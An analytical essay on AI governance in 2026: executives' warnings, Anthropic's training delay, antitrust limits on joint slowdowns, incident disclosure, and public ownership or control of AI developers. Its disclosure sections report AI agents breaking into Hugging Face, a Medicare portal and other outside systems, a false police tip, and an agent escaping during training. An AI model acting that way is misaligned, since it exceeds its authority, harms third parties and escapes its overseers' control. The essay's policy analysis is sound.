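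Listeners can't see what an executive believes, so they must ask whether a company with no worries would have said the same thing. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. If its developer would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time when the model is dangerous, but also 60 per cent of the time when it is safe, because warnings attract attention, then a warning should raise their estimate only to 60 per cent. If warnings were harmful enough to the company that the developer of a safe model would issue one only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling. A warning is more convincing when the company also does something it would avoid if it didn't mean what it said.

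### Washington's complaint

*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October, lawmakers and White House advisers had come to see the AI industry's leaders as a political liability. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, said they were bungling their attempts to sell AI to the public. Senator Bernie Moreno, also a Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Curi's sources wanted AI executives to talk about their products' benefits and leave talk of catastrophe to others, as the heads of other large industries do.

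The critics don't all want the same thing, however. Moreno thinks Amodei frightens people too much. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, objects that Sam Altman asks the world to accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits, and says billionaires can't be trusted to keep people safe. A more optimistic message might satisfy Moreno but would confirm Khanna's complaint.

Townhall's columnist argues that the companies' "horror-story strategy" only turned people against AI. The warnings may have added to public worry, but most voters already wanted a slowdown in 2023, when far fewer people were paying attention to Amodei. People also have reasons to dislike AI that are unrelated to talk of extinction. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

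The best reply to the complaint is that keeping quiet would be worse. Thousands of employees know what the companies fear, and Jacob Coxon's resignation showed how quickly one of them can make it public. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about their products, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had deceived the public for decades. Administration officials who were tired of Anthropic's warnings were also angry when it told them late about its own models' misconduct, which one of them described to Curi as "hiding the ball."

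That reply defends telling people about dangers, but not every way of doing so. A hospital that learns a named model can exploit a certain kind of software flaw knows what to fix, but it can't act on a prediction of disaster within six months. Curi's sources also complained that executives promise prosperity and warn of doom in the same appearance, which leaves listeners unsure which to plan for.

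### What Anthropic held back

Both leading developers slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped some training while it improved its monitoring and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in and delayed a launch at the end of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

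Anthropic went further on November 30. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and CBS News carry Amodei's reasons for wanting a slower pace, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) lists the main measures:

- **Pretraining delay.** Anthropic postponed the first and largest stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.
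- **Pause on releases.** It will not release new frontier models to the general public until it is better at detecting misuse.
- **A 14-day wait.** It will not use a newly trained model that advances the frontier to develop future models for the first 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The group wants a much longer slowdown, until 2040 according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), so it has some reason to stress how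 little this one achieves. Still, a small effect is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and so does everyone else's research. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

The estimate covers only the training delay. The 14-day wait could matter more if new models soon do most of the work of designing their successors, although Anthropic can keep using its older models in the meantime. The extra time may also be worth more than it sounds if engineers use it well. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and plans to move over 100 more people to safety and security work.

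The delay is a stronger signal than an essay because Anthropic gave up some of its lead, which a company interested only in publicity would be reluctant to do. But the signal is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors did not seem to regard the sacrifice as serious, although they may also have been reacting to something else.

Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic's record gives people reason to notice the difference. According to PC Gamer, the company dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training or deploying more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. That may be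 true, but it also means that competition can override a promise just when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

If slowing down alone achieves little, developers could slow down together. The July 2026 staff petition on "pacing the frontier" said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Its full text, in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier. Amodei made a similar appeal on September 12, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division publicly agreed with him the same day.

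Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They argue that a joint slowdown would give customers less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

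Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers who sued do not object to a company slowing down by itself, only to "collective restraint" in place of individual responsibility. Their evidence for an agreement looks thin. Four executives publicly endorsed the same idea, but that does not show they promised one another to act on it. The subscribers also cite the July petition, but its signatories were asking a government for help, which antitrust law generally allows.

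If the companies did make a deal, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court replied that companies can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had sought an antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

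Antitrust officials were sceptical. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson says "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 government statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats.

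That statement covers only the easier half of the problem. Two developers can probably tell each other about a prompt that makes AI agents attack outside systems. Agreeing not to train stronger models before March would be a far bigger legal risk. A law that made every developer wait would avoid that risk, because the companies would be following an order from Congress rather than an agreement among themselves. Until such a law passes, a developer that wants to slow down without legal risk has to do so alone and hope that others follow.

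### Admitting failures

OpenAI and Anthropic published many reports of misconduct by their models in 2026. By October 16, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of varying seriousness, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's count. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) describes an OpenAI disclosure that its models had unexpectedly used the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company said the models reached only public information. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

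Some of these reports came quickly and others months late:

| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 9–13 | The public, in July | Under three weeks |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | June | The Australian government, in September | About three months |
| Claude sends a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website | July | The public, on October 9 | More than two months |
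| OpenAI agent escapes during training | September 20 | The public, by September 26 | Under a week |

Part of the delay came before the companies knew anything had happened. Philadelphia's police complained that Anthropic was slow both to detect the false tip and to report it. By contrast, Hugging Face had its own record of the attack, so OpenAI could not have stayed silent for long. Better monitoring would therefore speed up disclosure even at a company that already wants to be open.

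The rest of the delay was Anthropic's choice. Amodei joined Trump at the White House in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on October 8 and published its account the following evening, a Friday. The company told Curi it had briefed the White House and the agencies once it had finished its reviews. Checking the facts first is sensible, but a short early notice would have let the agencies run their own checks. Developers say the administration has not made clear how they should report incidents.

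Openness did little to shield OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny. On September 30, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of both companies that had begun months earlier. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, an evaluator. California is using OpenAI's published incident count against it in court. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they publish would make the most secretive one look safest.

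The public had apparently noticed by October, when 73 per cent of ABC's respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, more than saw a high risk of lost jobs. But the disclosures do not seem to have changed opinion about AI's pace much. In January, before the incidents, around 60 per cent thought its use was moving too fast, and in October 64 per cent thought its development was too fast. The questions were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but a collapse in confidence should still have been visible.

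### What usually follows admissions and promises

Research on other organisations gives some support to admitting failures early. In a 2005 experiment by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen, participants who read about a crisis at a company found the company more credible if it had revealed the crisis itself than if somebody else had revealed it first. Those who found the company more credible also thought the crisis was less severe. An experiment like this can't show how people react to dozens of admissions over several months.

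Hospitals offer real-world evidence about admitting mistakes. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters after the change. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan at the time, so the policy may explain only part of the drop. Still, lawsuits did not surge when the hospitals admitted mistakes. The hospitals also spoke directly to the people they had harmed and offered compensation, whereas a developer that discloses a mistake in a Friday-evening blog post does neither.

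Voluntary restraint has a worse record. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* that the evidence shows self-regulation doesn't work, and one example from the chemical industry supports her. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They found that members improved no faster than non-members, and found some evidence that they improved more slowly. The programme then had no real penalties for members that ignored it.

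Self-regulation can work better when regulators inspect companies closely. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to keep that promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record.

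AI developers make many promises but face little outside inspection. In 2026, METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, who concluded that its AI development was running roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors. The company has since promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received everything that phrase implies.

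Companies have legitimate secrets to protect, and publishing a method for faster AI research would defeat the purpose of slowing down. A government inspector could see such evidence without publishing it, as bank examiners do with confidential accounts. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A developer that agrees could give its evaluators a contract it can't cancel because it dislikes their findings, and let them say publicly when it has withheld something they needed.

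## Would public ownership or public control make advanced AI more legitimate?

Some critics of AI companies object that a few investors will collect most of the wealth from models trained on everybody's writing. Others object that a few executives decide what to build. A yearly payment to the public could satisfy people who care about the money, but it wouldn't give them any more say over a developer's next model. A public representative on the board would change who decides without paying anyone.

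### Sharing the profits

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a national fund. He wants the public to receive money from these companies and have a say in how they are run. Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports that a company would pay a one-time tax in shares once its annual AI sales reached $200 million. Sanders values the fund at nearly $7 trillion and expects it to pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

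A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, no more than four members could come from one party, and some seats would be reserved for labour, privacy and AI safety. The bill would also give companies like Google 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. It has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

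Sam Altman has suggested a much smaller plan, under which the leading American developers would each give 5 per cent of their stock to a body like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend (Reuters, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, FT reports*, 2026). OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation (Avcioglu, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, 2026). Anthropic has instead explored a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans out of taxes on the AI industry.

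President Trump called government stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing". When TIME later asked whether he would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, days after Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign, the company agreed to sell the government about 10 per cent of its stock for $8.9 billion. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake's value rose to as much as $61 billion before falling to roughly $41 billion. Intel (2025) told investors that the Commerce Department must vote its shares as the board recommends, with some exceptions. The government therefore gained little direct say in how Intel is run.

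A stake in one company would pay each person very little. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, which is about $5,100 for each of the United States' roughly 342 million residents.

| Public share of a $1.75 trillion company | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | $87.5 billion | $875 billion |
| Value per US resident | about $256 | about $2,560 |
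| Yearly payment per resident at 3% | about $8 | about $77 |

Sanders reaches $1,000 by having the fund take half of many companies, including firms that build data centres and robots, and pay out 5 per cent a year. These payments would gradually weaken public control, because young technology companies seldom pay dividends and the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, a 50 per cent stake would shrink to about 30 per cent in ten years, and the commission would lose votes in proportion.

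Some industry leaders think AI's image would improve if all Americans shared in the wealth, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). The October ABC poll gives some reason to doubt this, since AI's benefits to individuals had not persuaded most people that it was good for society. An $8 payment is unlikely to change many minds, but a $1,000 payment, which nobody has tried, might.

### The state as owner, customer and regulator

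Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues for a public fund that owns shares but does not vote them. Developers benefit from public research, energy infrastructure and government contracts, so the public has a claim to some of the gains. Because the fund would not vote, officials couldn't use it to dictate what a model says. A developer might also prefer giving up a little stock to facing a hostile public, so Kalash warns against letting companies buy "political indulgence" this way.

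Even if its shares carried no votes, a government that owned part of a developer would have mixed motives, because it also buys the developer's models and regulates them. Suppose it owned 5 per cent of Anthropic and was considering another order like the one that took Fable offline in June. If the order cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the public would lose $8.75 billion. Officials might still issue it, but they would have a reason to hesitate unrelated to safety. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares such a government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

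Voters could come to share the same motive. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, halved the state's dividend to help close a budget gap, and he lost much of his support as a result. If every household received a dividend from AI, a politician who wanted to slow AI down would have to explain to them why their payments might shrink.

The government already gains when any AI company prospers, because it taxes all corporate profits at 21 per cent. A stake in one company would also give it a reason to favour that company over its rivals. After the Intel deal, Scott Lincicome, also of Cato, worried that technology companies would buy inferior Intel chips to please Trump, according to Fortune (2025). Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading developers would reduce favouritism among them, but the government would still have a reason to protect them from startups.

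Kalash would keep the fund separate from any ministry that buys or regulates AI, and would rule out bailouts and antitrust exemptions. These rules are sensible, but the officials who regulate AI would still know what the fund was worth. A tax on AI profits would share the money with less conflict, though it would raise nothing from a company that had yet to make a profit, even if its value had soared for years.

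### Trusts and foundations inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal bodies meant to put the public's interests ahead of investors'. Both are also public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a stated mission. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic's mission is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The public can't enforce that mission, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors balance it against profit, and in a listed company of this size they need at least $2 million of stock.

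Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a commercial company. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits | None | About 26% of the company's stock at the reorganisation |
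| Power over directors | Elects a majority of the board | Appoints the whole board and can remove its members |
| Power to block a release | Only through the directors it elects | Its safety committee can halt a release |
| Main weakness | A large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers | Most of its directors also sat on the company's board at the reorganisation |

OpenAI's arrangement has faced harder tests. In 2023 its nonprofit board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but its attempt failed after nearly all the staff threatened to leave with him. Their departure would have left the nonprofit in control of an almost empty company.

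The nonprofit did better when public officials supported it, which suggests that a private body meant to protect the public interest needs the backing of a public authority. In 2024, OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, objected to parts of the plan, and in May 2025 the company said the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general later negotiated further conditions, including the safety committee's power to halt a release.

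Anthropic's trust has had no comparable public confrontation. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees resisted when the company weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic prepared to give Dario Amodei and other founders stock with extra votes. These votes could protect the company's mission from impatient investors, but they would also make the founders harder to overrule.

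Both bodies can make it easier to delay a profitable product, because some of the people deciding would not lose money from the delay. They do less for a citizen who asks what right the company has to decide, because nobody elected the trustees either.

### Asking the public how models should behave

Both companies have also asked ordinary people for advice. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a chatbot's constitution, a list of principles for training it. The participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

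The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two constitutions overlapped by about half, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and access for disabled people. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

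The experiment showed that public input doesn't have to make a model worse, but Anthropic adopted little of it. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights. The method also left out the hardest questions. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so neither view entered the constitution, whereas a vote in a legislature would have had to settle the question.

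OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 in May 2023 for experiments in democratic input. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners tried methods such as video discussions and AI-assisted surveys. They found that people's opinions could change from day to day and that it was hard to get polarised groups to agree. OpenAI set up a small team to continue the work. In August 2025 it reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. Most of their views matched the company's published rules for model behaviour. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some rules and kept others.

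The ten grants cost $1 million in total, less than OpenAI spent on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. A larger limitation, which Lazar and Pascal identified, is that the developer keeps control of the process. It could give up some control by promising in advance to adopt the result on a specific matter, such as how many innocent people a police model may wrongly flag. Neither company's exercise included such a promise.

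### Putting governments in charge

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a much larger transfer of power. It imagines that the first project to build AGI improves its system so quickly that no country can resist it. Whoever controls the system could then disarm every army and would in effect become a world government. Corporate rules were never designed for that, and a chief executive might outwit the board or simply ignore it. The essay therefore favours a project with these features:

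- **Several governments lead it.** If one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it.
- **Only democracies govern it.** The essay doubts that the United States would share power with every country, and cites a survey in which support for rule by a strong leader or the military was much lower in the likely member countries.
- **The arrangement is temporary.** Members must renegotiate it after a set number of years, when they know more.
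- **Votes are weighted and fixed.** Otherwise a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.
- **Other countries benefit.** They also get credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, so they have less reason to attack it.

Forethought says that the risk of an accidental world government makes these features more attractive, but it doesn't claim they are best overall. Its own analysis contains a strong counterargument. It considers a private company the least likely developer to end up ruling the world, because the company's government can watch it and take it over, while no higher authority could do the same to a project run by governments. Forethought answers that the government would seize a successful private project anyway, probably in haste and without its allies. That is plausible, but officials making a late seizure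 would at least have to act openly against a company that can go to court.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. Compared with a private project and a purely national one, the partnership ranks best on five of the paper's seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety, but second on security and last on feasibility. It would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would bring in countries that make essential chips and machinery.

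These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and the legitimacy ranking looks generous because he expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting the others. The allies' main protection would be their ability to withdraw, which the Netherlands could use because it is home to ASML. A country with nothing essential to withhold would be consulted but have no power over the decisions, despite contributing.

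### Opening ownership to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI in private hands but letting people everywhere invest in it. One or more listed companies would have shareholders from many countries, including America's rivals. The host government would regulate the companies and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalize them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign owners to sell. Foreign leaders with money in the companies would have less reason to race against them or sabotage them.

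Bostrom argues that letting investors worldwide own shares in AI developers would be fairer to the world than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American held an equal share of a national project and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that global share ownership is slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92.

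The comparison is useful because it shows that "public" does not mean everyone. But both figures indicate extreme inequality, and comparing them by Gini coefficient equates money with political influence. An American without savings has a vote in a national project but not in Bostrom's company. Bostrom acknowledges this problem and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for the poor.

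Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 moved the industry closer to Bostrom's model for sharing profits. It did less to share control, because a foreign pension fund that buys ordinary shares can't outvote the founders or elect the trust's directors. Bostrom's protections for investors would rule out Sanders's 50 per cent tax, so a country would have to choose between reassuring foreign shareholders and keeping the right to claim a large part of the gains later.

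### The case against state control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects all government ownership of AI companies, including equity stakes, which he calls "soft" nationalization. He mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work. Competing companies find out by trying many and abandoning the failures, whereas officials would have to pick companies and designs to support, and would tend to protect their choices. He also worries about free speech, because a government that owned the most widely used chatbots could influence what millions of people read. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

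This argument is strong against Sanders's commission, which could vote half the shares in every major developer. It is weaker against a small fund without voting rights, which leaves companies free to compete. It also applies to one version of Bostrom's model, in which the government helps a single company win by hindering its competitors and waiving antitrust law.

A more serious objection is that a state with advanced AI might no longer need its citizens' cooperation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it to monitor everyone and become a "despotic Leviathan".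 Or private groups could become so capable that the state can't enforce its laws, leaving an "absent Leviathan".

Some research suggests that factory work helped democracy because large groups of workers could organise and were hard for rulers to suppress. A government that could replace striking workers with machines would have less to fear from them. It would also need fewer officials. Today, an unlawful order to spy on the opposition has to pass through many people, any of whom may refuse or tell a journalist. If AI agents carried out the order, those safeguards would disappear unless somebody had trained the agents to refuse.

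Private ownership keeps one of these checks outside the government, which is why Anthropic's usage restrictions irritated the Pentagon. But a developer that no government could overrule would also threaten liberty. The corridor argument therefore supports dividing control between the state and several companies, with courts able to restrain both.

### When institutions are not healthy

Public control has a real claim to legitimacy if elections, courts and the press work well, because voters can replace officials who misuse a model and courts can stop unlawful orders. Even then, a national project could escape these checks through secrecy. Bostrom notes that only a few congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died. To be legitimate, a project would therefore need to give legislators and judges access to its secrets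 from the start.

The same plans look much more dangerous if a president can ignore the limits on the office. Sanders's commission would be independent by law, but so was the Federal Trade Commission when Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025. A president who could replace Sanders's commissioners would control half the votes in every large AI company, and could use them to install friendly executives or remove a restriction on surveillance.

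The government's dealings with Nvidia show that public and private interests can already mix. CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in returning Jensen Huang to his job as chief executive, and that Trump has considered a government stake in the company. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. Even if that is true, an investor can't easily tell whether the government is acting as a regulator, an owner or a friend.

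In a country where voters and courts cannot reliably correct a government's abuses, it would be safer to share profits through an ordinary tax and leave voting power with many separate owners. A company there would also have a better moral case for refusing the government's demands. But private ownership is only a partial protection, since an arbitrary government can threaten a company it doesn't own. An alliance would help more if its members had real vetoes, which the US-led partnership would not give them.

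Institutions can also fail by being too weak. Even an honest agency may be unable to control a developer if it cannot hire anyone who understands frontier models. It needs engineers and the right to inspect models more than it needs shares in the company, because officials must understand the models to vote those shares well, just as they must to regulate well.

Trump has built most of the government's portfolio without asking Congress. The Cato Institute counts stakes in 41 companies now, and DeHaven expects Democrats to investigate these investments when they take control in January. Their inquiry would be an early test of whether legislators can oversee a president who invests on the public's behalf.
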